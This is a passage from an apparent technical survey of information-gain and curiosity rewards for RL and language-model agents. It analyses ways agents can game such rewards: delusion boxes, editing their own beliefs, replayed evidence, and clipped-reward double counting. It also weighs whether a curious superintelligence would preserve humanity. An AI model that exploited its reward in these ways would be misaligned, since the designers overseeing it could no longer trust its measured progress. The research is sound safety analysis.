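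Ring and Orseau argue for these claims but do not fully prove them. They analyze a version of the knowledge-seeker that already knows the true world when it plans, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

For an agent that seeks information gain, a standard result gives a firmer reason. The box's output depends on the unknown $\theta$ only through the true observation $O^e$, so for any program

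$$I(d(O^e);\theta)\le I(O^e;\theta)$$

In the two-door problem, a box that always plays "left" gives 0 bits, while listening directly gives 0.390 bits. A box that swaps "left" and "right" also gives 0.390 bits, because the agent knows how to swap them back. A surprisal reward lacks this protection because it also rewards unpredictable noise. If the box could toss coins, the Shannon and Square agents that Aslanides tested would be rewarded for observing the random results, as they would be for watching a noisy television.

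Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent with a working delusion box already receives the maximum reward, so in the simple case they analyse, it only needs to survive. A knowledge-seeking agent also needs to survive, but survival alone earns it no reward. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

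The argument requires that the agent update its belief exactly by Bayes' rule, that the true world be among its hypotheses, and that the agent be unable to edit its belief. The box alters only what reaches the sensors, while the reward is calculated from the agent's belief. An agent that could edit its belief could switch between 99.9% "left" and 99.9% "right", earning about 9.9 bits of KL divergence each time without listening. Rewarding the fall in entropy instead would limit the gain to 1 bit, but the agent could still get it by setting its belief to certainty.

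### Scoring the world model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a different defence, which also works for agents with goals other than knowledge. The agent learns a model of the environment from its actions and observations, then computes its utility from the hidden states in that model. If $h$ is its record and $z$ a possible history of hidden states, then

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h)\,u(h,z)$$

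Hibbard's main example has three hidden on/off variables that step through a fixed cycle, except that one of them takes the wrong value once in a hundred steps. The agent gets readings of two of the variables and earns a reward of 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite these readings, but then it would lose track of the cycle and its guesses would eventually be right only half the time, so it leaves them alone.

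If the agent believes with probability $p$ that the third variable is on, its best guess has an expected utility of $\max(p,1-p)$. This is the reward for correct guesses described earlier, and accurate observation raises it for the same reason. The designer can also choose a more useful variable than a hidden switch, such as whether a particular person is healthy.

The agent fails if nothing in its learned model matches the designer's description, or if several things do. It also loses its reason to keep observing once it has an accurate model of a deterministic world, because it can then predict everything. Hibbard supports the proposal with examples rather than a general proof. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contains a theorem that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the inner state of the world. However, Hibbard considers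 model-based utility different in spirit from the functions in that theorem.

### One recording, heard three times

An agent can also deceive itself without any box. Suppose it hears "left" at the two doors, but the sound is a recording of a single reading, and the agent plays it twice more. The replays contain no new evidence, so the warranted belief stays at 0.85. If the agent's model treats all three as independent readings, the result is:

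| Playback | Agent's belief in "left" | Reward (bits) | Warranted belief | Warranted reward (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.850 | 0.390 | 0.850 | 0.390 |
| Second | 0.970 | 0.115 | 0.850 | 0 |
| Third | 0.995 | 0.023 | 0.850 | 0 |

The agent collects 0.528 bits, of which 0.138 are unearned. A reward for falling entropy would give it 0.951 bits, making the mistake more rewarding. The penalty on uncertain beliefs that Zamboni and colleagues used against the hallucination problem would also make the mistake more rewarding, because the agent's mistake here is being too certain.

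The replays soon stop earning reward, but the false belief remains and discourages the agent from checking it. At its belief of 0.995, the agent expects a genuine new reading to provide only 0.010 bits, compared with 0.209 at the warranted belief. In the original game, it would also expect a reward of about 9.4 for opening the right-hand door, when the true expected reward is −6.5.

A correct model would represent the sound as a recording. It would then predict each replay with certainty, and the reward would be zero.

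### Forgetting and wrong models

Suppose the agent also forgets what it heard after every playback. Its belief returns to 0.5, and replaying the same recording earns it another 0.390 bits. Ten playbacks would earn 3.9 bits, although the question had only 1 bit of uncertainty. A reward for reducing entropy prevents this only if the designer also subtracts the rise in entropy when the agent forgets.

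An agent that plans as if it will remember everything would not seek out this extra reward. But a policy trained by trial and error could learn to exploit it, because the agent does receive the reward. Neural networks are prone to the problem, since training on new data can erase what they learned from old data.

The proofs that curiosity fades do not apply to an agent that forgets. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe an agent called Inq that usually pursues an external reward but sometimes takes a step of an "expedition", a plan chosen for its information gain. The probability of each such step is proportional to the information Inq expects from the whole expedition, up to a cap. Inq's prior has finite entropy, which limits how much it can expect to learn in total, so its probability of exploring falls to zero. An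 agent that forgets can learn the same things again, so its total information gain may not be limited in this way.

The proof also requires the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses. If it isn't, even information gain can keep an agent watching pure noise. Suppose an agent is sure that a coin lands heads either a quarter or three quarters of the time, but the coin is actually fair. Each head triples the odds in favour of one hypothesis and each tail triples them in favour of the other, so the odds drift back and forth and never settle. Whenever they are even, the agent earns 0.19 bits from the next toss. In 1,000 tosses this happens about 25 times on average, including the first toss, so the agent earns about 4.8 bits from those tosses alone, even though it started with only 1 bit of uncertainty.

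In other cases, a wrong model makes the reward fade too early. If one false hypothesis fits the data better than the others, the agent can become confident in it and see nothing left to learn. Model-based utility doesn't help either. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair.

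Inq avoids the problem in theory by considering every environment that a computer could simulate, but no real computer can do this. A practical agent considers a much smaller range of hypotheses, such as those a neural network of fixed size can represent.

### Exploration that cannot be undone

Even when the agent's belief is correct, the reward ignores any penalties for getting the information and whether anyone can use it. In the original tiger game, opening a door reveals where the tiger was, which is worth 1 bit, while listening is worth 0.390 bits. An agent that is rewarded only for information and looks one step ahead would open a door immediately, regardless of the penalty of 100 for meeting the tiger.

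Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops that assumption. It considers "asymptotically optimal" agents, whose expected reward in any computable environment eventually approaches the best available from wherever they are at that point. An agent that has fallen into a trap can still meet this standard, because it only has to do as well as any agent could in the trap.

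The proof first shows that such an agent must keep trying every plan. Suppose it stopped trying one. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but gives maximum reward forever if the agent tries the plan once more. The agent must also do well in that environment, so it cannot stop trying the plan. It can try the plan less and less often, but the number of attempts must grow without limit as long as the opportunity keeps coming back.

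If each attempt at one of these plans has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and that chance approaches zero as the attempts continue. With probability one, therefore, the agent is either destroyed or eventually has no more recognisable opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because in the real world an agent that cannot even harm itself has lost most of its power to act. If only the agent's average performance has to approach the optimum, a slightly weaker version of the result still holds.

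The theorem assumes that the true environment never offers endless near-maximum reward. The known agents that meet either standard don't need this assumption, because they are designed to try everything anyway. They include Inq and BayesExp, which both explore for information gain.

This seems to conflict with the claim by Orseau and colleagues that their 2013 knowledge-seeking agent avoids inescapable traps. The two results concern different agents:

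| | Knowledge-seeker (2013) | Asymptotically optimal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Information | External reward |
| What the agent must do | Maximise expected information under its own belief | Approach the best reward in every computable environment |
| Why it explores or stops | Weighs what it may learn against what a trap would prevent it from learning | Cannot permanently dismiss any plan |

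The knowledge-seeking agent can decide that a cliff is not worth testing. Leike and Hutter report that the agent is asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments, but this optimality is measured by information instead of external reward. When little information is left to gain, a policy that learns nothing is also close to optimal, so asymptotic optimality doesn't require the agent to try everything.

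However, the agent avoids a trap only if it suspects the trap and looks far enough ahead to count the information it would lose. Inq plans each expedition only up to a fixed last step, so it doesn't count the information it would lose after a trap on that step. More importantly, an action that kills a bystander doesn't count as a trap if the agent can still continue its research.

An agent that maximises expected external reward may sensibly stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that this date will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the action gives nothing at step 100, the agent's estimate of the chance that it will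 ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103, and another attempt would lower the expected value to less than 0.46. The agent then stops trying and may never get the higher reward, but it avoids the harm that can come to an agent that must try everything.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a human. Information gain determines how likely the agent is to hand over control. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to hand over control. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert at the task but must be someone who can be trusted not to cause a disaster, and the theory provides no way to find such a mentor.

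### Would a maximally curious AI preserve humanity?

Elon Musk has argued that an AI's curiosity could keep people safe. When he launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he reasoned that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). In February 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI trying to understand the universe would want intelligence to spread, because understanding requires intelligence. He said that it would also be curious about where humanity is heading, and that people are more interesting than rocks. He argued that eliminating humanity would free enough material for only a few more robots and would lose "the information associated with humanity". He called this a matter of probabilities, not certainties.

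Musk also told Patel that an AI cannot understand the universe if it is delusional. Ring and Orseau's analysis supports this, under the conditions above, since an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for false inputs. The step from seeing people accurately to preserving them is harder to defend. It depends on what "interesting" means, and each reward discussed so far gives a different answer:

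| What the AI seeks | Does its interest in people last? | What could compete with them |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | Yes, while they are unpredictable | Random static |
| Information about the rules | No, it fades as the AI learns how people work | Anything it understands less well |
| Information about the present state | Yes, while they are unpredictable | Anything else that keeps changing at random |
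| Certainty about the present state | No, because people make the world harder to predict | An empty solar system |

The blogger Scott Alexander raised versions of these problems in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), within days of xAI's launch. He noted that random noise is more complex than people by some formal measures, and that scientists who built colonies of contented rats returned to less pleasant experiments once they had learned what happened. He also argued that an AI that wanted to know the position of every atom could get that knowledge by destroying the solar system, because it would then know that nothing was there.

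Musk's argument is strongest when the reward is for information about the present state, because people keep doing new things. But this reward favours watching people, whatever condition they are in. In the shooting game, the agent that Rhinehart and colleagues trained on this reward kept a monster in view without shooting it, but had no reason to help the monster either. Alexander notes that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

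Patel objected that humans try to understand the universe without expanding chimpanzees' territory. Musk replied that humans have created protected zones for chimpanzees. When Patel asked whether this was the best people could hope for, Musk answered that an AI "with the right values" would care about expanding human civilisation. That may be true, but people would then depend on those values for protection, and curiosity alone would not give an AI those values.

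Comparing humans only with rocks is also too easy. Patel asked why an AI would not prefer the more interesting things it could make from the same atoms. Musk replied that a few more copies of the same robot would add little. That is a good answer if the alternative is identical robots, but it doesn't cover an AI that could design many new kinds of mind. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that for almost any set of values, the most fascinating minds to study would not be human. Preserving information also doesn't require living people. The AI could keep a record of them or run simplified simulations, as Alexander suggests.

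Musk is right that even a weak interest could be enough if keeping people alive took almost none of the AI's resources, but that protection would last only until the AI had a better use for the Earth.

The argument also requires developers to build an AI that is curious in the intended way and stays so. Alexander points out that training rewards curious-looking behaviour, which many goals could produce. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that a capable AI doesn't need to enjoy discovery, because it can estimate how useful information will be and seek it for that reason, as the agent in the original tiger problem does when it listens. An AI that started with a curiosity drive might replace it with this more efficient calculation.

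Musk told Patel that humans would not control something vastly more intelligent than themselves. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, gives Musk credit for admitting this, but objects that Musk still plans to build it. Alexander would instead make the AI follow orders first. Its developers could then tell it to be curious, and to stop if the results were bad, whereas an AI built only to be curious would have no reason to obey.

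## How do information rewards work for language-model agents?

Researchers train language-model agents to seek information by asking questions or running searches. From the replies, the agent has to work out something it cannot see, such as a patient's illness or the word another player has in mind. That unseen fact is the hidden state of a POMDP whose actions and observations are text. Designers usually reward only the final answer, so if the agent fails after twenty questions, its good questions earn no more than its bad ones. An information reward instead scores each question by how the reply changed the agent's belief about the hidden state.

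### Reading a belief from a language model

A language model receives text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Designers have to infer the model's belief from its outputs because it does not store a list of hypotheses and their probabilities.

The most direct method uses the probability of one particular answer. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, do this for Twenty Questions, in which the agent asks yes-or-no questions to identify a secret word. After each reply, they add a short prompt to the conversation and compute the probability that the model would continue with the correct word. If the word has several tokens, they multiply the tokens' probabilities.

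This method measures one wording at a time. "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" can be the same answer, but the model splits its probability between them. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) therefore samples 12 answers and groups those that a second model judges to imply each other. The belief in a group is the total probability of its members. The entropy over the groups, called semantic entropy, measures uncertainty about meaning instead of wording.

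In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) have the model label a hypothesis true or false 30 times, with some randomness in its replies. They use the share of "true" replies to estimate the probability the model assigns to the hypothesis.

During training, the designer often knows the correct answer even though the agent does not, just as a roboticist with a simulator knows the true state. The reward can then depend on whether the agent's belief in that answer is rising. If the designer doesn't know the answer, the reward can depend only on how much the agent's beliefs have changed or how certain the agent has become.

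### Scoring a question against the true answer

Let $b_t$ be the probability that the agent gives to the secret word after turn $t$. The belief-change reward of Auzina and colleagues is based on

$$\Delta_t=\log\frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}}$$

Bayesian surprise averages this log ratio over all hypotheses, while the reward here uses only its value for the true answer. If the agent's model is correct, both have the same expected value, which is the information gain.

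Bayesian surprise and scoring against the truth give different rewards when an agent misinterprets its evidence. In the two-door problem, an agent that mistook a replayed recording for a second reading earned 0.115 bits of Bayesian surprise. Scored against the truth, it would gain 0.190 bits in the 85% of cases where the recording was right and lose 2.312 bits in the others. On average it would lose 0.185 bits, so this scoring would penalize the mistake.

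Auzina and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 1,000 secret words. A larger model answered the questions. Both agents first learned to imitate example games. The researchers then compared their reward with StarPO, an existing method that gives every turn the same credit for the game as a whole. The success rates on 433 new words, with a limit of 20 questions, were:

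| Training | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Imitation, then StarPO | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| Imitation, then belief-change reward | 24.8% | 33.7% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the last figure as 35.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has about 670 billion weights but no special training for the game, succeeded 14.4% of the time.

The advantage carried over to other tasks. In a murder mystery with five suspects, the larger agent's first-attempt success rate was 28.5 percentage points higher than its StarPO counterpart's. In a customer-service test, the difference was 11.1 points. When the researchers raised the limit in Twenty Questions to 50, the larger agent's lead grew to 26 points.

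### Paying twice for the same gain

The reward used in training counts every fall in belief as zero. On each turn the agent receives

$$r_t=r_{\text{result}}+0.1\,\max(\Delta_t,0)-\text{penalties}$$

where $r_{\text{result}}$ is 2 if the agent eventually finds the word. Without the clipping at zero, the belief changes over a game of $N$ turns would add up to $\log(b_N/b_0)$, whatever happened in between. With it, they add up to that amount plus the total of all the falls. A belief that falls and then recovers therefore earns the same gain twice.

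Suppose the tiger is on the left and the agent hears "left", "right" and "left":

| Reading | Belief in "left" | Change (bits) | Clipped change (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "left" | 0.85 | 0.766 | 0.766 |
| "right" | 0.50 | −0.766 | 0 |
| "left" | 0.85 | 0.766 | 0.766 |
| Total | | 0.766 | 1.531 |

Clipping also makes self-deception rewarding again. The agent with the replayed recording keeps its gain when the recording is right and loses nothing when it is wrong, so it receives an average reward of 0.162 bits even though it learns nothing.

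Auzina and colleagues clip the reward because training worked worse without clipping. Unclipped changes in belief ranged from about −22 to 24, and large negative values could overwhelm the reward for finding the word. Even with clipping, training collapsed when they raised the weight on the belief change from 0.1 to 0.5 or more.

The design limits the double reward by capping a game at 20 turns, deducting 0.05 for each turn and deducting 1 for a repeated question. A detour of two turns, one that lowers the belief and one that restores it, therefore incurs 0.10 in turn penalties. With natural logarithms, the detour earns more than that if the belief falls by a factor of more than about 2.7. This is a small change compared with the recorded range, so the turn penalty alone is a weak safeguard.

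The way training assigns credit is a stronger deterrent to lowering the belief just to be rewarded for raising it again. The method, a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), plays a group of 16 games, compares the reward on each turn with the rewards on the same turn in the other games, and makes questions with above-average rewards more likely. A question that lowers the belief gets no credit for the later recovery, so the agent has little reason to ask one on purpose. In practice, repeated questions and long games declined faster than under StarPO, whereas an agent seeking the extra reward would have made both more common.

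### A scorer that does not change

In this scheme, the model that asks the questions also supplies the belief, so training changes both the agent and the measure of its success. Dou (2026), in *CIGPO*, computes the reward with a frozen copy of the model instead. If $y^*$ is the correct answer, $q$ the question and $e_{\le t}$ everything the agent has read up to turn $t$, the reward for reading a document is

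$$r_t=\log p_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid q,e_{\le t})-\log p_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid q,e_{<t})$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen model's probability. Falls count in full, apart from a safety cap of 50 in either direction, so before any rescaling a fall and a recovery cancel out.

Dou tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several documents. An agent with 3 billion weights had up to three turns to choose documents and answer. The main score, F1, measures the word overlap between its answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1.

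With a reward for the final answer alone, GRPO raised the score from 0.252 to 0.430 in 50 training steps, but the agent then began to produce malformed output, which carried a fixed penalty of −2. By step 150 all of its output was malformed, so every attempt in a group had the same score. No attempt was better than average, and training had nothing to reinforce. With the information reward, the score reached 0.518 after 200 steps, and 12.3% of the output was malformed.

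This may be due more to GRPO than to information. Dou suggests that any sufficiently varied reward for the intermediate turns might have prevented the deadlock. The groups contained only two attempts each, which makes ties far more likely than in a group of 16. The results also come from one run of each method on one dataset, and the share of exactly correct answers fell from 24.2% to 15.0% over the last 100 steps. The reward does seem to track useful reading. Its total averaged 4.06 in attempts that ended in a correct answer and 2.10 in well-formed attempts that ended in a wrong one, although easier questions could also explain that difference.

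### Confidently wrong

Hu and colleagues start with a reward equal to the fall in semantic entropy when their agent, InfoReasoner, reads the documents it has retrieved. It can be computed without knowing the correct answer, but they point out that it could encourage the agent to become confidently wrong.

For example, suppose the agent is evenly split between the right answer and a wrong one, and a misleading document raises its belief in the wrong one to 0.9. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.469, so the agent earns 0.531 bits. The reward they use in training therefore depends on the group of answers $c^*$ that has the correct meaning:

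$$r_t=\log p(c^*\mid q,e_t)-\log p(c^*\mid q)$$

where $e_t$ now stands for the documents from one search. The misleading document then costs the agent 2.32 bits. So although the paper's theory is about reducing uncertainty, its training needs the correct answer, as the methods of Auzina and Dou do.

Two cases show what the reward adds to a score for the final answer. In one, the agent was asked whether *Instinct* and *Popular Mechanics* are both magazines. Its search found a page about a song called "Instinct" and scored −0.915. In the other, the agent's search found who played the hitman in a film, but the agent then gave the wrong answer. The search still earned 0.808, while a reward for the final answer would have counted that search as a failure.

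The formula compares each search with the question alone, not with what the agent has already read, so a second search that returned the same documents would earn the same reward again. InfoReasoner averages the rewards over all searches, which removes most of the incentive to repeat one. But the formula can undervalue documents that are useful only together. For example, one question asks where the band behind the album *Love Bites* was formed. One document names the band and another gives its place of origin. In the paper's test, the two together raised the belief in the correct answer by more than the sum of their separate effects.

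Hu and colleagues report that a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 34.6% accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks when the information reward had a weight of 0.6, compared with 29.9% without the reward. Four other weights gave between 30.4% and 32.7%, with no consistent trend, so part of the 4.7-point gain may be luck in the choice of weight. Sampling and grouping the answers made training take 1.9 times as long, but the finished agent does not need either step.

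### Searching without an answer

AutoDiscovery receives a dataset but no question, so it has to work without a correct answer. It proposes hypotheses about the data, writes code to test them and analyses the results. The model's weights stay fixed, and the reward instead guides a tree search that chooses which earlier finding to build on. The search favours branches that have often led to surprises, with a bonus for branches it has rarely tried.

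Suppose the model judges a hypothesis true in $k$ of $n$ replies before the test and in $k'$ of $n$ replies after seeing the result. Agarwal and colleagues treat the replies like coin flips and represent the belief as a distribution over the chance of "true". Its average is

$$\frac{1+k}{2+n}\ \text{ before the test, and }\ \frac{1+k+k'}{2+2n}\ \text{ after it.}$$

The KL divergence between the two distributions measures the size of the surprise. The search receives a reward of 1 if the average crosses 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

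The team ran the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5% to 29% more surprising results than other search strategies that used the same reward. The team then compared Bayesian surprise with three simpler rewards, which ask the model directly whether a hypothesis is surprising, interesting or useful. Three people with postgraduate degrees in technical fields assessed each of 1,620 hypotheses:

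| Reward | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| "Is it surprising?" | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| "Is it interesting?" | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| "Is it useful?" | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring the change in belief was much better at finding what surprises people than asking the model what is surprising. But the surprising findings were no more interesting or useful to people than the others.

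Because of the threshold at 0.5, overturning a firm belief can earn nothing, while a slight change in belief can earn the full reward. If all 30 replies are "true" before the test and only one is afterwards, the average falls from 0.97 to 0.52, which does not cross the threshold. If the number of "true" replies goes from 16 to 14, the average falls from 0.53 to 0.50 and earns the full reward. A revision in February 2026 replaced this reward with one that grows with the change in the average.

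The same revision also tests how the model, GPT-4o, weighs evidence. Its initial belief that health is a strong predictor of lifespan was 0.96. After being given 25 statements in favour and 25 against, it classified the claim as true about half the time (0.51), as would be expected with no initial belief either way. Under Bayes' rule, equally strong evidence on both sides would have left the belief at 0.96. The formula above gives 0.74, which is a compromise between 0.51 and 0.96 rather than an exact update.

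A search for surprising results also tends to find flukes. Among 500 tests on one dataset, some will contradict a sound belief by chance, and those results earn a high reward. Reviewers judged about 98% of a sample of experiments to be valid and correctly programmed, but a correct program can still produce a chance result.

### When poor questions and poor updates reinforce each other

The change in an agent's belief is a useful measure of a question only if the agent updates its belief in response to the replies. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on final answers alone can fail to teach an agent to do this. The paper distinguishes the ability to choose informative questions from the ability to use the replies to update the belief, and each is hard to learn without the other. In the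 two-door example, an agent that ignores what it hears gains nothing by listening, so training does not reinforce listening. If the agent never listens, it has no readings from which to learn how to update its belief.

The researchers observed this in MediQ, a task in which the agent questions a simulated patient and then answers a medical question. During training the agent's score rose, but its questions did not become more informative. To find out how much the agent relied on the replies, they replaced every reply with "Unknown":

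| Agent | Score with real replies | Score with "Unknown" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
| After training | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |

The trained agent did better overall but got only about half as much from the conversation. It also stuck more closely to its first judgement, with its consistency score rising from 78.7 to 92.8. When the researchers kept the same questions but had a stronger model or a fixed rule do the updating, informative questions correlated much more strongly with high scores. The questions had therefore been valuable, but the agent's poor updating had kept their value from showing up during training.

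Zou and colleagues also prove a bound on how fast such an agent can improve. Let $I$ be the progress towards the truth that a perfect updater would make with the agent's questions, and $C$ the progress that the agent's own belief makes. When both are small, one training update of size $\eta$ changes them by at most about

$$\Delta I\le\eta\,\alpha\,C,\qquad \Delta C\le\eta\,(\beta_I I+\beta_C C)$$

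where $\alpha$, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ are constants that depend on the task. Questions improve slowly when updating is poor, and updating improves slowly when both are poor. The result rests on several assumptions about how rewards and beliefs are related. It implies that an agent in this condition needs many updates to escape, not that it can never do so.

Their remedy, AReW, labels individual steps as good or bad. A question is good if the reply contains new information, and an update is good if the agent's stated confidence in the correct answer rises, so assigning the second label again requires knowing the answer during training. AReW then shifts credit from bad steps to good ones within the same conversation. With three good questions and one bad one, each good question gains a third of a fixed amount and the bad one loses the full amount. The total credit stays the same, so the agent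 can't gain by asking more questions.

For a model with 7 billion weights, the scores were:

| Task | Final answer only | With question labels | With both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a user's preferences | 18.3 | 32.0 | 80.3 |
| Troubleshooting, easy | 37.3 | 43.7 | 41.0 |
| Troubleshooting, hard | 21.3 | 36.0 | 42.3 |

Zou and colleagues report improvements in 27 of 28 comparisons. When they reversed half of the labels at random, which left the labels with no information, the score on the preference task was still 30.3, well above 18.3. Either part of the benefit doesn't depend on what the labels mean, or scores vary a lot between runs. Still, the drop from 80.3 to 30.3 suggests that accurate labels matter.

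In a simulated telephone-support task, training on the final result led the agent to use its own tools less and less and have customers make repairs themselves. AReW used signals such as failed tool calls and completed steps in this task. After 70 training steps, the average reward was 0.50 with AReW and 0.20 without it.

A belief-change reward computed from the agent's own belief gives a good question no credit if the agent ignores the helpful reply, because the belief stays the same. A frozen scorer like Dou's can still credit the question, provided the frozen model uses the evidence well.

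### Rewarding confidence alone

Some methods reward a model for being confident without giving it anything new to observe. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, whose method is called Intuitor, uses self-certainty as the only reward. For a response of $n$ tokens, self-certainty is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D(U\,\|\,p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the model's distribution for the $i$-th token and $U$ gives every token the same probability. The score is high when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) applies the same measure to a robot's choice of actions. With only two possible tokens, a split of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.74 bits, whichever token is correct.

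Other methods reward low entropy in the model's tokens or treat the majority of its own answers as correct. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that the certainty measures all reflect how concentrated the model's output is. The model observes nothing, so it gains no information about the outside world. Training also changes the weights that determine the model's confidence, much as if an agent could raise its reward by editing its own belief.

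Such a reward can still improve accuracy when the model can already work out the answer but does so unreliably. Suppose each of 100 problems has two possible answers, and the model gives one of them 60% of the time. If this more frequent answer is right on 70 problems, the model's accuracy is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. Training the model to always give its more frequent answer raises its accuracy to 70%. But it then always gets the other 30 problems wrong, whereas before it got them right 40% of the time.

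*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports that Intuitor matched GRPO with verified answers on mathematical problems. Intuitor was also competitive with GRPO, and sometimes better, on code generation and instruction following, which it was not trained on.

Later work found that such gains may not last. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang and colleagues found that untuned models trained with rewards based on entropy and self-certainty at first performed as well as those trained on verified answers. With further training, they fell below their starting performance. Models already tuned to follow instructions gained little from these rewards.

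*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) notes that optimising self-certainty can also lead to entropy collapse, in which the model's output loses nearly all its variety. To counter this, the paper's method ranks the tokens in each of several responses to the same problem from most to least certain, compares certainty across the responses at each rank, and trains on only some of these comparisons. The paper reports better results than earlier methods of this kind. The reward still comes entirely from the model's own probabilities, so it cannot correct an error that the model makes confidently in every response.

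## How do designers check that the agent is exploring usefully?

An intrinsic reward that rises during training shows only that the agent is getting better at earning it. In the checkerboard experiment by Elmoznino and colleagues, the surprisal reward rose while the agent's data became steadily less useful. A falling reward could mean that the agent has learned all it can, become confident in something false, or found a dark room. Designers therefore need checks that do not rely on the reward, and their options depend on how much of the truth they can see.

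### With a simulator

A designer who can see the hidden states can count how often the agent visits each one, as Zamboni and colleagues did in their small grids. The designer can then spot an agent that collects many views from one spot, or one whose belief about the state keeps changing while it stands still. But the counts don't measure learning, as Viteri and colleagues showed with a three-state environment.

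To measure how useful the agent's data are, the designer can give them to an exact reasoner and score its predictions of things the agent did not observe. An exact reasoner is a program that is given the possible rules and applies Bayes' rule without error. Suppose one agent listens twice for a tiger behind one of two doors, while another watches two tosses of a fair coin. The coin-watcher receives more surprisal, 2 bits against an average of 1.82. But the listener's data leave the reasoner with an average of only 0.40 bits of uncertainty about which door the tiger is behind, while the coin-watcher's data leave it with the full 1 bit.

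In the checkerboard experiment, Elmoznino and colleagues scored every agent's data with a single exact reasoner, whichever model had supplied the rewards. They also collected 1,000 records from a random policy and looked at the top tenth according to each reward. The records with the most surprisal were concentrated on the noisy tiles, while those that scored highest on the researchers' own reward were elsewhere. A designer can run this comparison before training any policy on the rewards.

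The exact reasoner measures only the data the agent collected, so an agent can pass this check and still draw the wrong conclusions from good data. The score also depends on which cases the designer holds out for testing. In the noisy version of Alchemy, the test excluded transitions that began with the unreliable stone, because nobody could have predicted them. If a designer excludes something important by mistake, the score will not show whether the agent ignored it. The simulation criterion of Viteri and colleagues avoids this choice by covering every plan the agent could have followed, but the calculation is practical only in very small worlds.

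### With later tasks

Exact reasoning is also impractical in most large environments, so designers often test whether exploration helps the agent learn a task later. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) made this test a standard benchmark. An agent first controls a simulated robot for up to 2 million steps with only an intrinsic reward. It then has 100,000 steps to learn a task with an ordinary reward. The benchmark has 12 tasks, four each for a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm.

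One benchmark study compared eight intrinsic rewards, using the same learning algorithm and ten runs for each. The best methods reached 40% to 70% of the score an agent gets after 2 million steps of training on the task itself. When agents received exact coordinates, an agent with no pre-training did about as well as most of the pre-trained ones. Pre-training helped more when agents saw only camera images, although most methods then scored 20% to 50% lower than with coordinates.

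In 9 of 18 comparisons, pursuing the intrinsic reward for longer during pre-training did not improve the later score or made it worse. Poor exploration may not be the only cause. At the start of each task, the agent keeps its trained networks but loses the data it has collected, so it could collect excellent data and still score badly because its latest behavior doesn't suit the task. Laskin and colleagues suggest that better methods of fine-tuning (training on the later task) might solve part of the problem. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports that agents learning from images do better when they also have a world model.

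A good task score shows that pre-training taught the agent something the task needed, such as how to balance, but not that the agent explored the rest of its environment. These robot simulations also have little randomness, so an agent that seeks out noise can still score well. Plain prediction error gave the best results when agents learned from images.

### Changing the environment before the test

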